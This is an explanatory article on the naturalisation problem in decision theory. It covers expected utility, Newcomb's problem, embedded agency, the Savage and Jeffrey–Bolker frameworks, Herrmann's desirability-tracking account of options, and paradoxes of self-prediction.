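# The naturalisation problem in embedded decision theory: fitting first-personal choice into a physical world

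## What the naturalisation problem is

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its options. To a physicist, the same agent is a physical system made of the same sorts of parts as everything around it. The naturalisation problem is how to show that a decision problem, stated from the agent's own standpoint, can be compatible with physics. It is a philosophical problem, though some recent work on it comes from researchers who want a theory of machines that reason about themselves.

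In the usual example, a woman stands at a table with a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill on it. She may take one of them, and she cares only about money here. Described as a decision problem, the scene has two options, and she should take the ten because it would make her five dollars richer than the other bill would. The scene can also be described as a physical process, in which light bounces off the paper into her eyes, nerve cells fire, signals reach the muscles of her arm, and her fingers close on one of the bills. This description contains no options, and a physicist could in principle write all of it without the words "can", "should" or "instead".

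She takes the ten in both descriptions, but they seem to conflict over whether she could have taken the five. In the decision problem, she can take the five, and she compares the value of doing so with the value of taking the ten. In the physical process, her arm makes only one movement, and if the earlier state of her body and the room determined that movement, taking the five looks impossible. The descriptions also seem to conflict over whether her comparison of the two sums or the firing of the cells determines what she takes. This second conflict is easier to resolve, because her comparing may simply be the firing of the cells under a coarser description. The same reply doesn't work for taking the five, because she never makes a movement that could be described that way.

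### Expected utility

Decision theorists split a choice into a few parts. The options, or acts, are the things the agent takes herself to be able to do. The states are the ways the world might be that bear on the result, and each option together with each state gives an outcome. A utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome, and a credence is her degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities it might lead to, weighted by her credences in the states:

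EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × u(*a*, *s*), summed over the states *s*.

Suppose the woman has a credence of 0.2 that the ten is counterfeit and worth nothing. Let one dollar be worth one unit of utility. Taking the ten then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and taking the five, which she is sure is real, has an expected utility of 5. She should still take the ten, and would have reason to switch only if this credence rose above one half.

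She had to work out a number for the five to reject it, so the theory has to include the act she doesn't perform. All the numbers in the sum come from her own beliefs and values. Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, works with a theory of this kind because it describes how a rational agent would reason from her own perspective, whether or not her beliefs are true.

It is also hard to specify what the agent's options are. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) argues that an option should include nothing the agent is unsure of, but should also be specific enough to distinguish each available act from every other. The woman can't be quite sure that her hand won't slip, so "taking the ten" fails the first requirement, while "trying to take the ten" leaves open what trying physically is. Schwarz finds that the two requirements often conflict and that no existing proposal meets both.

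### Determinism and chance

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws, fixes its state at every time. If it is true, the state of the world a century before the woman's birth, plus the laws, entails that she takes the ten. Her thinking is among the causes, so it doesn't follow that she would take it whatever she thought. But that earlier state and the laws also fix what she thinks. The philosopher Richard Taylor made this point in 1963, in a passage that Ismael quotes in *Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism* (2013). He argued that the inner states that move a person's body arise from circumstances older than the person, and that none of them could have been different given what came before. Ismael resists the argument on the ground that science has undermined the everyday idea of a cause that makes it seem threatening.

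Chance alone does not remove the difficulty. Suppose that the laws, given everything about the earlier state of the woman and the room, leave a probability of 0.9 that she takes the ten and 0.1 that she takes the five. Both acts are now physically possible, whereas determinism allowed only one. But the past and the laws fix these probabilities as firmly as they would have fixed the act, and nothing about her settles which act occurs. If her hand goes to the five because an atom decays in her brain at the critical moment, this is something like an accident. A choice is supposed to depend on the chooser's comparison of her options, and this sort of chance weakens that dependence. Some philosophers think that free choice requires chance somewhere in the process, but even they need something more to explain how the agent controls which act occurs.

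### Newcomb's problem and two rules of choice

The physical facts about the chooser have so far stayed in the background of her decision, but in Newcomb's problem they become part of it. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, asks the reader to imagine a being that has often predicted people's choices and has never, as far as anyone knows, been wrong about yours. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, give the usual sums. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone or take both. Before you choose, the being predicts your choice and puts the million in the opaque box if it predicts that you will take only that box. Otherwise it leaves the opaque box empty.

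| | Being predicted "opaque box only" | Being predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an option by what you would expect on learning that you take it. In the formula for expected utility, it replaces the credence in each state with the credence in that state given the act, Cr(*s* | *a*). If you think the being is right 99 times in 100 whichever way people choose, then taking the opaque box alone is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking only the opaque box, and would do so for any predictor with an accuracy above 50.05 per cent.

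Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that values an option by what taking it would bring about. Your choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, so CDT assigns the same probability to each possible content whichever option you are considering. If your credence that the million is there is *q*, taking the single box is worth $1,000,000 × *q* and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000, so CDT recommends taking both whatever *q* is. The rules agree about the two bills on the table, because the woman's reaching for the ten is no evidence about whether it is counterfeit.

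The predictor in Newcomb's problem needs only a good enough physical model of you, which ties the puzzle to naturalisation. Suppose that the prediction is based on an earlier state of your brain, and that your act follows from that same state. When you consider the option you will not take, you can either hold the prediction fixed and imagine that a reliable predictor made a mistake, or let the prediction change with the act and imagine a different past. The description of the problem doesn't settle which of these you should imagine.

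### Agents outside and inside their environment

Much of decision theory avoids such questions by placing the agent outside the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game is in effect a function from button presses to pictures. If he asks what would happen if he pressed another button, the answer is simply whatever the function returns for that input. He never has to think about himself, since he isn't in the game.

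AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner, is the mathematical counterpart of Alexei. At each step it sends out an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that might be producing what it receives, and a program ℓ bits long has a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so shorter programs count for more. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI, so none of its hypotheses describes AIXI itself. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic, meaning that the agent is made of a different kind of stuff from its environment.

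An embedded agent is a physical part of the environment that it models and acts on. Examples are Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy and the woman at the table. Emmy is part of her environment, and the action she takes is one more fact about it, so she has no separate function to feed inputs into. She will take only one action, so it is unclear what it means for her to choose one that is better than the rest. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of embedded agents. They have no well-defined input and output channels, they are smaller than their environment, they can reason about and improve themselves, and they are made of parts similar to the rest of the environment.

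The mark about size can be set aside here. It raises the hard question of how a small mind can model a large world, but the conflict at the table would remain even if the woman could reason perfectly. Herrmann separates two ways to naturalise decision theory. One is to study agents with limited computing power. The other is to ask how any agent, however capable, could see herself both as a part of nature and as someone who decides. Herrmann takes the second way and assumes an ideally rational agent to exclude computational limits.

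### The statement that gave the problem its name

The name comes from an exchange on an internet forum. In *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* (2020), Wentworth asked when it is valid to describe running code as an agent that maximises something, leaving out how the code does its calculations. Jessica Taylor commented on the post that the detailed description of the code and the simplified one are both third-personal, and proposed starting from first-personal descriptions instead. A first-personal description is given from the standpoint of an agent who observes and acts, such as "you can take either bill". A third-personal description covers what exists and happens without taking up any agent's standpoint, such as "at noon a hand closed on a ten-dollar bill".

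Taylor defines the naturalisation problem as showing how first-personal decision problems could be compatible with physics. Taylor argues that decision problems are first-personal, starting with the language used to state them. In the story of the two bills, "you" are in a room, and "the" table is presumably the one in front of you. If the ability to take either bill is part of the story, then choice is part of the problem before anyone offers a theory of it. On Taylor's view, the standard mathematics of expected utility, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is first-personal too. It concerns a "you" whose options have various possible consequences, and to apply it to somebody else one has to guess what consequences that person expects. The puzzle about free will and determinism then arises when people describe a world third-personally and ask under what conditions a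 first-personal description is true of it. Taylor thinks solving the naturalisation problem is "hard, perhaps impossible" if physics is third-personal, and may be possible if physics is first-personal too.

Taylor calls physics first-personal for two reasons, both conditional. If physical things are perceptible, they stand in some relation to somebody's observations. If they are causes in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's sense, they stand in some relation to somebody's actions. For Pearl, a causal claim is about what would follow if someone intervened to set a variable.

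These claims are not equally well supported. It is close to a plain fact that people state decision problems in the first person, but it doesn't follow that a third-personal physics must leave choice out. A town map can be accurate and complete without a "you are here" arrow, and a reader can use it once she works out where she is. Choice might be like the arrow, something an agent adds to a complete physical description by locating herself in it. Or the ability to do otherwise might be a further fact that locating herself would not supply. The reasons for calling physics first-personal are open to a similar doubt, because people could learn physics by observing and intervening without physics being about those activities. Wentworth, replying to the comment, admired the idea but was working in the opposite direction, and hoped to find a third-personal reading even of probability.

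The puzzle is older than its name. In *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man* (1962), Sellars describes the philosopher as facing two pictures of "man-in-the-world", each presented as complete. The manifest image is the framework in which people first became aware of themselves as people, since refined by careful observation and statistics. Theorists build the scientific image by postulating things nobody can perceive to explain the things people can. Sellars wanted to fuse the two images rather than let the scientific one overrule the other, as he took Spinoza to have done. One obstacle was what he called a familiar objection, that persons who make genuine choices between genuine alternatives cannot be physical systems evolving under laws of nature. Herrmann takes this objection as a starting point. Sellars added that the laws might be "statistical or non-statistical", so he too did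 not expect chance to help.

Sellars's distinction does not quite match the one between first-personal and third-personal. The manifest image contains trees, tables and other people, all of which can be described without taking anyone's standpoint. A philosopher could therefore reconcile the two images of the table and the bills and still have to explain the woman's "I can take either".

A solution to the naturalisation problem has to answer several questions, and a good answer to one may be no help with the next.

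- What must a model contain if the woman who uses it is one of the things in it, and what in the model marks the taking of a bill as hers to decide?
- Can she have a credence that she will take the ten while she is still making up her mind?
- If the past and the laws fix that she takes the ten, which of them should she suppose to be different when she considers taking the five?
- What if logic rules out the other act, as it does for a program that can read its own code? Demski and Garrabrant describe a program of this kind that takes the five because it has proved that taking the ten would bring it nothing.
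- Which of the events in a physical model are her observations and her actions?
- Can one recover her choice from a physics that mentions no agents, does the causation in that physics itself depend on agents, or does physics have to start from someone who observes and acts?

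## Decision models that include the agent who decides

When the woman at the table thinks about the two bills, she can also wonder which one she will take. A model of her reasoning should therefore include her. Herrmann asks what such a model must be like for the woman to see herself in it as someone who decides, and looks in her beliefs and desires for a feature that identifies a decision.

### Richness and austerity

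Herrmann's naturalism is first-personal because it concerns nature as the agent believes it to be. If she thinks there may be angels, her model can contain angels. She doesn't have to believe in determinism or any particular physics. Her picture of herself as a decision-maker only has to fit her own picture of how the world works, so an agent with badly mistaken beliefs about physics could meet this requirement. Herrmann accepts this, though he thinks a full account would eventually have to fit our best physics too.

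He sets two requirements, richness and austerity. Richness requires the model to include everything the agent reasons about, herself included. She must also be able to take the same attitudes towards herself as towards anything else. If she can have a credence that the ten is counterfeit, she can have a credence that she will take it (some philosophers deny that she can while she is still deliberating). Austerity requires the model to include only what the agent thinks possible. If she is certain that the bills will not turn to gold, the theory may not require her to have a view on how much she would like it if they did.

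Austerity is the more demanding requirement because it limits the use of counterfactuals, claims about what would be true if something were different. Once the woman is certain that she will take the ten, no possibility in her model has her taking the five, so she has no alternative to evaluate. Herrmann therefore has to construct the woman's alternatives from her uncertainty about what she will do.

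*Deference and Decision*, a paper forthcoming in *Theory and Decision* and listed on PhilPeople, examines two principles. The first, which is close to austerity, is that in judging what to do you should ignore the value of anything your evidence rules out. The second is that if you know what a better-informed version of yourself would do, you should already do it. The paper proves that no decision theory can satisfy both principles if it agrees with EDT and CDT wherever those two agree. A defender of the first principle must therefore reject either the second, which sounds like common sense, or some verdict that EDT and CDT share.

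### Savage's framework

Economists mostly use the decision theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, which separates acts, states and outcomes. The states are outside the agent's control, and an act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. Taking a $10 bill, for example, is the function that assigns $10 if the bill is genuine and nothing if it is counterfeit.

Savage derived numbers for an agent's beliefs and desires from her preferences among acts, rather than assuming them at the start. He proved that if her preferences meet certain conditions, there is exactly one set of credences in the states, and essentially one set of utilities for the outcomes, on which she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

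The proof requires the agent to rank every function from states to outcomes. The woman's decision has two states (the ten is genuine or counterfeit) and three outcomes ($10, $5 and nothing), so she has to rank nine functions. She can carry out only two of them. One of the other seven pays her $10 only if the ten is counterfeit. With ten states and ten outcomes, there are 10<sup>10</sup> functions, or ten billion.

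Herrmann argues that this breaks austerity, using an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. If the states concern tomorrow's weather and the outcomes include nuclear war, one of the acts brings war if it rains and peace if it doesn't. The agent has to rank this act against every other. But she believes nothing she could do would make war depend on rain. To treat the act as possible, she would have to change her beliefs about what causes wars, which are among the beliefs the ranking was supposed to measure.

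Savage's framework also fails richness. The agent has credences in states but none in her own acts, so she can't assign a probability to taking the ten. The framework also leaves out how she comes to believe that an act is available, although learning that she could start a war by affecting the weather, for example, would change many of her other beliefs.

Savage can be partly defended. He meant his axioms for "small worlds", simplified problems that an agent sets up for a particular purpose, and nobody expects such a problem to contain all of her self-knowledge. This excuses the omission in practice, but it leaves open how she could include herself in a larger model. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) repeated the case against Savage, and a reader replied in the paper's discussion that one can make the framework rich by stretching the word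 "state" to cover facts about the agent. One can, but this makes the framework even less austere. If "I take the ten" is a state, then the act of taking the five must have an outcome in that state too, so the agent has to evaluate taking the five in a world where she takes the ten.

### The Jeffrey–Bolker framework

Jeffrey's alternative, for which Ethan Bolker supplied much of the mathematics, has only one kind of object, the proposition. Three well-known theorems derive expected utility from preferences, and *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) distinguishes them by what the agent ranks: lotteries in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, acts in Savage's, and propositions in Bolker's. "It rains", "the ten is counterfeit" and "I take the ten" are all propositions, and the agent can believe or want any of them.

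One can think of a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, where the possible worlds are those the agent herself thinks possible. The propositions form an algebra, which means that if she can consider A and B, she can also consider "not A", "A and B" and "A or B". Her credences are a probability function P that gives every proposition except the contradiction more than zero. A second function, v, measures how much each proposition contributes to the value of her prospects as a whole. It adds up over incompatible propositions as probability does, but it can be negative, which makes it a signed measure. The desirability of a proposition is then

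U(A) = v(A) / P(A).

This is the average value of the worlds in which A is true, weighted by her credences. Suppose the woman has a credence of 0.9 that she will take the ten, and still has a credence of 0.2 that the ten is counterfeit, whichever bill she takes. The worlds in which she takes the ten contribute 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2. Dividing by 0.9 gives 8, which is the expected utility of taking the ten on the ordinary calculation. Her credence in her own act cancels out, so the result is 8 whether or not she thinks she is likely to take the ten.

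Bolker's theorem starts from an agent's preferences among propositions and relies mainly on two conditions, Averaging and Impartiality. Averaging requires that if A and B are incompatible and she prefers one to the other, "A or B" lies between them in her ranking. Impartiality gives a test for equal credence. Suppose she is indifferent between A and B, and C is something better that is incompatible with both. If she thought A less likely than B, C would make up a larger share of "A or C" than of "B or C", and she would prefer "A or C". If she is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", she therefore thinks A and B equally likely. Impartiality requires this test to give the same answer whatever C is. The theorem alone does not fix a unique set of credences, and Herrmann assumes extra conditions that do.

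Replacing functions with propositions changes what she should prefer. Suppose she gives war a value of −1,000 and a probability of 0.001, fine weather a value of 10 and a probability of 0.5, and an unexpected billion dollars a value of 100 and a probability of one in a million, and is certain that no two of these will happen together. Suppose also that two acts bring war in the same states, and that in the remaining states one brings the billion and the other brings fine weather. In Savage's framework, she must prefer the act that can bring the billion, because she prefers the billion to fine weather. In Jeffrey's framework, she instead compares the propositions "war or fine weather", with a desirability of about 8, and "war or a billion dollars", with a desirability of about −999. The second is so much worse because, if she learned that it was true, she would be almost certain that there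 would be war. The desirability of each proposition depends on how likely she thinks the outcomes in it are, whereas Savage's acts assign outcomes to states regardless of how likely she thinks those outcomes are.

The framework thus uses few kinds of object, but the agent is among them. Readers of the 2025 post raised difficulties about both features. One pointed out that a probability of zero doesn't always mean impossibility. If a physical constant can take any value in a continuous range, each exact value may have a probability of zero, although one of them is true. A model that drops everything with zero probability can't contain the proposition that the constant has exactly that value. Bolker's algebra avoids the contradiction because every proposition in it divides into narrower ones, so it contains ranges of values but no exact values. The agent therefore can't consider the constant's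 exact value, but it is hard to see what decision would require it.

The other difficulty raised in the discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* is more serious. Each day for seven days, a woman wakes in a room with two envelopes, one of which holds $100. She takes one, then forgets doing so. On the first day the money is in a random envelope, and on each later day the experimenter puts it in the envelope she did not take the day before. If she thinks on waking that the chances are even, and always takes envelope 1, she will expect $350 for the week but get only $50 on average, because after the first day the money is always in envelope 2. If she allows for her habit, her credence that today's money is in envelope 1 should be one in fourteen. But then she should take envelope 2, and since she would reason the same way every morning, she no longer has the habit on which that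 credence depended. The reader who raised the case concluded that "today the money is in envelope 1" is not a proper proposition. A reply granted that some cases of this sort may have no stable credence, but held that if the agent has a credence in the proposition, the model should contain that proposition. That seems right as a reading of richness, but it means that including an agent in her own model doesn't guarantee that she has anything coherent to believe about her situation.

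### Which propositions are options

Even with this framework, the woman can't tell from her model what she is deciding about. With the numbers above, "I take the ten" has a desirability of 8, while "The ten is genuine" has a desirability of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5. If she tried to make true whichever proposition she found most desirable, she would try to make the ten genuine. Whether it is genuine isn't up to her, but neither P nor v represents this. Jeffrey defined an act as a proposition that the agent has the power to make true if he pleases, and left users of the theory to specify which propositions those are. Herrmann regards this as a failure of richness, since working out what one can do is part of deliberating.

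The omission also affects the desirability of propositions that are not options. *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (2013) objects that averaging over worlds, as Jeffrey's formula does, treats the agent as waiting passively while nature determines which world is actual. The news that Joe has gone to get his gun, for example, is less bad if the agent can leave in the next taxi. A rich model can account for this by including her credence that she will leave if Joe goes for his gun. That credence should be high, since leaving is much better for her than staying, but Jeffrey's axioms don't connect her credence that she will leave with how much she wants to.

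Schwarz starts from what an agent is able to do. Someone who has fallen out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever she wants, but a hiker at a junction will go left or right depending on what she believes and wants. Schwarz treats a decision as an inner control state that links an agent's beliefs and desires to her movements. A decision is available to her if some variation in her beliefs and desires would lead to it, and she can do something if an available decision would bring it about. Without the reference to decisions, the definition would count believing that Sydney is the capital of Australia as something she can do, since some variation in her beliefs might include that one, but nobody can come to believe it by deciding to.

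On this account the woman can take the five, because if she had thought the ten was counterfeit, she would have decided to take the five and her hand would have gone to it. But we still need to explain how she should represent the decision when she compares it with others. Schwarz illustrates the problem with an expert marksman, who can voluntarily hold his rifle in thousands of slightly different ways but could not describe any of them precisely.

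Schwarz's solution is easiest to see in a robot with a motor command L, which normally makes it move left. The robot's probability function includes L\*, a tag for that command. The robot has learned that given L\* it moves left with probability 0.8 and stays where it is with probability 0.2, because the floor may be slippery. To choose, it compares the expected results of its tags. When it settles on one, it becomes certain of that tag and the command follows. The tag does not describe the command or the movement, and it is logically independent of every ordinary proposition. Schwarz proposes that human options are also tags of this sort. The marksman can have thousands of them without being able to put any into words.

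This proposal probably does not meet austerity, mainly because of the tags. Schwarz says that they are not genuine ways the world might be, and austerity admits only what the agent thinks might be so. The tags also fit badly with richness, because the agent would be representing her choices by a special kind of item that she uses for nothing else. The counterfactuals in Schwarz's definition of an available decision are less of a problem, because they belong to the theorist's account of the agent and need not appear in her own model. They would cause trouble only if she had to use them to find her options, since she may be certain of her actual beliefs and desires.

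If we reinterpreted a tag as an ordinary proposition about an inner state that the agent can't describe further, she would become certain of a contingent fact about the world merely by making up her mind. Schwarz introduced the tags to avoid this. He sees that they are in tension with Jeffrey, who wanted choices to be ordinary parts of nature, and suggests that they might even support the idea that agents must treat their choices as interventions from outside the natural order.

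### Strong desirability tracking

Herrmann tries to identify an agent's options from the pattern of her credences. As she learns, her credences follow her desires about the things she thinks she controls. If the woman learns that the ten is counterfeit, taking the five becomes better for her, and she becomes more confident that she will take it. Learning that her garden needs water makes rain better for her, but it doesn't make her more confident that it will rain.

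To state this exactly, let E be a piece of evidence and L(E) the event that she learns E and nothing more. The two differ because E may be true without her finding out. Take a set of propositions exactly one of which is true, such as "I take the ten" and "I don't". Herrmann calls the set strongly desirability tracking if, for each member A, she might learn some evidence E such that

- given E, A is more desirable than every other member B: U(A | E) > U(B | E);
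- given that she learns E, she is certain of A: P(A | L(E)) = 1.

There must also be no exceptions. For anything she might learn that makes a member the most desirable, her credence in that member must go to 1 when she learns it. She has all of these conditional credences and desirabilities now, before learning anything, so the test applies to her present state of mind.

Herrmann's example comes from Keats's poem *Hyperion*. The titan Hyperion is wondering whether to fight the young god Apollo for control of the sun. Fighting would be worthwhile if Apollo were alone, but not if his sister Artemis joined him. Hyperion can ask Phoebe, the goddess of prophecy, whether Artemis will join in. Phoebe may ignore him, but if she answers, she will be right. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration, and retreat has a value of zero whether or not Artemis joins in.

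| What happens | Hyperion's credence | What he does | Value to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artemis joins, and Phoebe tells him | 0.30 | Retreats | 0 |
| Artemis joins, and Phoebe ignores him | 0.10 | Fights | −100 |
| Artemis stays away, and Phoebe tells him | 0.45 | Fights | 100 |
| Artemis stays away, and Phoebe ignores him | 0.15 | Fights | 100 |

If Phoebe ignores him, he fights, because Artemis is likely enough to stay away that fighting is worth 20 on average. Retreating passes the test with the evidence that Artemis will join. Given this evidence, retreating is worth 0 and fighting is worth −100, and he is certain to retreat if he learns it.

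Fighting passes with trivial evidence, meaning a proposition that is true in every case, such as "Artemis will join or she won't". Given only this, fighting has a desirability of about 71 and retreating has 0. When Phoebe ignores him, he learns nothing more than this, and he is certain to fight. An option that needs only trivial evidence is the agent's default act, the one she performs if nothing changes her mind. Fighting doesn't pass with the evidence that Artemis will stay away. He never retreats when Artemis stays away, whether or not Phoebe tells him, so "I retreat and Artemis stays away" is impossible in his model and has no desirability to compare with that of fighting.

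The woman passes in a similar way if she might hold the ten up to the light and find that it is counterfeit. Taking the ten is her default, and evidence that it is counterfeit would make taking the five best. But if she is certain that both bills are genuine and cares only about money, nothing she could learn would make the five better. She is already certain that she will take the ten, so Herrmann would say that the original story of the two bills is not a decision problem from her point of view, even though it seemed obvious that she could take either.

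The test for strong tracking works only if Hyperion thinks Phoebe might ignore the question. Suppose he is sure that she will answer. Then either Artemis joins and he retreats, or Artemis stays away and he fights. He seems to have as much control over his conduct as before. But "I fight and Artemis joins" is no longer possible in his model, so fighting has no defined desirability given that she joins, and retreating can't pass the test. To restore the comparison, he would have to put a value on something he is certain won't happen, which austerity rules out. Herrmann's definition of strong tracking therefore doesn't capture the control of an agent who is sure to learn everything relevant before acting.

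### Weak desirability tracking

Strong tracking requires certainty that the act will follow once the evidence is in. Schwarz's doubts about options apply here, since the woman's hand may always slip and Hyperion's legs may fail him. Herrmann therefore has a weaker condition for partial control, and he connects this condition with Jeffrey's idea of trying. Jeffrey thought that some acts only change the probabilities of several propositions rather than making one true, and that a person who tries to do something raises the probability that it happens.

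A set of propositions is weakly desirability tracking if, for each member A, the agent might learn some E such that A is the most desirable member given E, as before, and

- learning E makes A more probable than the truth of E alone does: P(A | L(E)) > P(A | E);
- learning E doesn't make any other member B more probable: P(B | L(E)) ≤ P(B | E).

Again, anything she might learn that makes a member the most desirable must also raise that member's probability.

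Suppose Hyperion retreats with probability 0.7 if Phoebe tells him that Artemis will join, and with probability 0.2 if Phoebe ignores him. Phoebe answers three times in four. Given that Artemis joins, his credence that he will retreat, P(A | E), is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.575. Learning that Artemis will join raises it to 0.7. The comparison is with P(A | E) because Artemis's joining might affect whether he retreats even apart from his learning of it. If her arrival would make Hyperion's horses bolt, for example, retreat would be more likely when she came even if he had no say in it.

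The condition on the other members matters only when there are at least three members in total. Suppose three possible results are worth 10, 9 and −100 given E, and their probabilities before E is learned are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. If learning E changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the best result becomes more likely, but the average value falls from −1.6 to −23.3, so nobody would call this an exercise of control.

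Herrmann uses weak tracking to explain an example from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, in which someone is thinking of running a marathon but has evidence that she may give up even if she decides to run. She can expect her decision to make finishing more likely without expecting it to guarantee that she finishes. The marksman is harder for weak tracking to accommodate, because he has no propositions for the thousands of ways he can hold the rifle, and so has no credences about them that could track anything. Herrmann can reply that his agents are ideal reasoners who have a proposition for everything they control, but actual people are more like the marksman.

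### Whether tracking amounts to control

Herrmann calls it an open question whether tracking is sufficient for an agent to see herself as in control or only necessary, though he later argues as if it were sufficient. In his most general version of the condition, the agent can't say how she makes things better, and she only has to prefer learning E to E's merely being true, so U(L(E)) > U(E). Someone who simply likes knowing things would meet this condition, which is a reason to doubt that tracking is sufficient.

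A stronger objection applies to the main version too. Suppose Hyperion is certain that one of the Fates infallibly wrote down long ago whether he would fight. In every world he thinks possible, he fights if and only if the Fate wrote that he would. A proposition in this framework is a set of possible worlds, so "I fight" and "the Fate wrote that I fight" are the same proposition. If his credences show that he controls one, they show that he controls the other. Some evidential decision theorists might accept this, but most people would say that he controls whether he fights, but not what the Fate wrote.

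Herrmann considers two additions that might help. The first comes from Frank Ramsey, who held that an agent's present choice is, from her point of view, irrelevant to anything in the past. If tracking also required the options to be independent of the past, the writing would no longer count as under Hyperion's control, but neither would the fight, since his fighting is perfect evidence of what the Fate wrote. Herrmann thinks this addition is too restrictive in any case. The second replaces the conditional probabilities with causal ones, so that the agent's learning must cause the act. This would help if the record might be wrong, because Hyperion could then believe that learning about Artemis affects what he does without affecting what the Fate wrote. If he is certain that the record is right, his model has no world in which his act differs from what the Fate wrote, and austerity prevents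 him from adding one.

There are also doubts about whether tracking is necessary. Herrmann holds that if a set of propositions fails the strong test, the agent doesn't see herself as having complete control over it. Hyperion with a Phoebe who always answers is one apparent counterexample, and ties are another. Suppose the woman has two genuine ten-dollar bills in front of her and nothing she could learn would favour either. Neither can become more desirable than the other, so taking the left one and taking the right one are not separate options for her. Herrmann treats "I take one of the tens" as the option, and which one her hand goes to as a matter outside her control. This is consistent, but it sounds wrong to say that she has no control over which bill she picks up when she could pick up either by deciding to.

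Both kinds of doubt arise because Herrmann treats control as a feature of an agent's uncertainty, not of any single world. The woman takes only one bill in any one world, but her acts vary with what she learns across the worlds she thinks possible. Herrmann compares this with the statistician Bruno de Finetti's treatment of chance. De Finetti didn't believe in objective chances, but he proved that someone whose credences have a certain symmetry will behave as if there were chances she was uncertain about. Herrmann similarly hopes to keep what is useful in the idea of control without assuming a metaphysical power to do otherwise.

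The approach has a clear advantage for the naturalisation problem. An agent who knows that determinism is true can still be uncertain about what she will learn and do, and her credences can still track her desires. Her view of herself as a decision-maker therefore doesn't conflict with her beliefs about physics.

But Herrmann's account concerns only whether the agent sees herself as in control. If her arm has gone numb without her noticing, her credences can track perfectly while she controls nothing. Schwarz would say that she can't take either bill, because no available decision would move her arm. His definition concerns what her decisions would actually bring about, so unlike Herrmann's, it can count her as mistaken about her abilities. Ismael's account of freedom also uses causal models, whereas Herrmann's main version relies only on the agent's own forward-looking probabilities. An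 agent who meets all of Herrmann's conditions could still ask whether she really has the control she thinks she has, and he would need more than her credences to answer.

Herrmann concedes that what remains may be too weak to count as choice. Once the agent has taken in all the evidence, she is certain of what she will do, and there is no moment when she could do something else. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Isaac Levi between a rational agent, who uses principles of choice to judge her options, and a rational automaton, which only behaves as the principles prescribe and can predict that it will. Herrmann allows that people may be automata on his account, and that naturalism may require accepting this. He also recognises that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, among others, wants a notion of freedom that can support moral and legal responsibility, and that tracking doesn't provide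 one.

How serious this drawback is depends on how much of our ordinary talk about what someone could have done still makes sense without a real alternative. Herrmann thinks that much of it is advice about the future. If he tells a friend that she made the wrong move in a board game, he is pointing out something that should change her choice the next time she is in a similar position. A reply in the discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one of which always holds $100. When she says that she should have gone into the other room, she may just be learning where the money tends to be. The same reply concedes that not every use of counterfactuals can be explained this way. A person may regret a choice that she knows she will never face again, and if she is right that she should have chosen differently, that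 can't be explained as advice about future choices.

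## Whether an agent can predict its own choice

Suppose a woman is choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, and someone tells her, "You'll take the ten." Most people would still take it, but she may dislike being told what she is about to do and take the five to prove the speaker wrong. If so, other people may be unable to tell her what she will do, even if they know. Some philosophers think she can't predict her own choice either while she is still making up her mind.

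### Predictions that nobody can announce

Something without a mind can also defy a prediction in this way. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. When someone feeds it a prediction of which light it will flash, it flashes the other one. A short deterministic program could do this. But determinism seems to imply that a predictor who knew the laws and the whole state of the world could work out which light will flash, and it is puzzling what would happen if this predictor had to tell the box.

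Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no physical predictor could fully predict its own future. He claimed that it couldn't hold a complete description of itself that included the act of describing. He also used Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems in logic to question whether a computer could predict its own later answer to a mathematical question that it had no means of deciding. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, find neither argument convincing. The first concerns a limit on memory, and they are looking for a limit that would remain even with unlimited memory and speed. They answer the second by noting that one could build a predictor that prints an error message whenever it gets a mathematical question, which would make its answer easy to predict.

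Their own argument simplifies one that Michael Scriven published in 1965. Let P be the prediction, which the predictor must print at a set time, and let A be what the box does a little later. Each is either red or green.

- The prediction is correct only if P = A.
- The box receives P before it acts.
- Whatever it receives, it does the opposite, so A = not-P.
- The prediction is therefore correct only if P = not-P, which is true of neither colour.

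More knowledge would not help the predictor. Suppose it prints "red" whenever it can't find a consistent answer. Then anyone who knows this, including the predictor, can work out that the box will flash green. But the predictor still can't print "green" and be right, because the box would then flash red.

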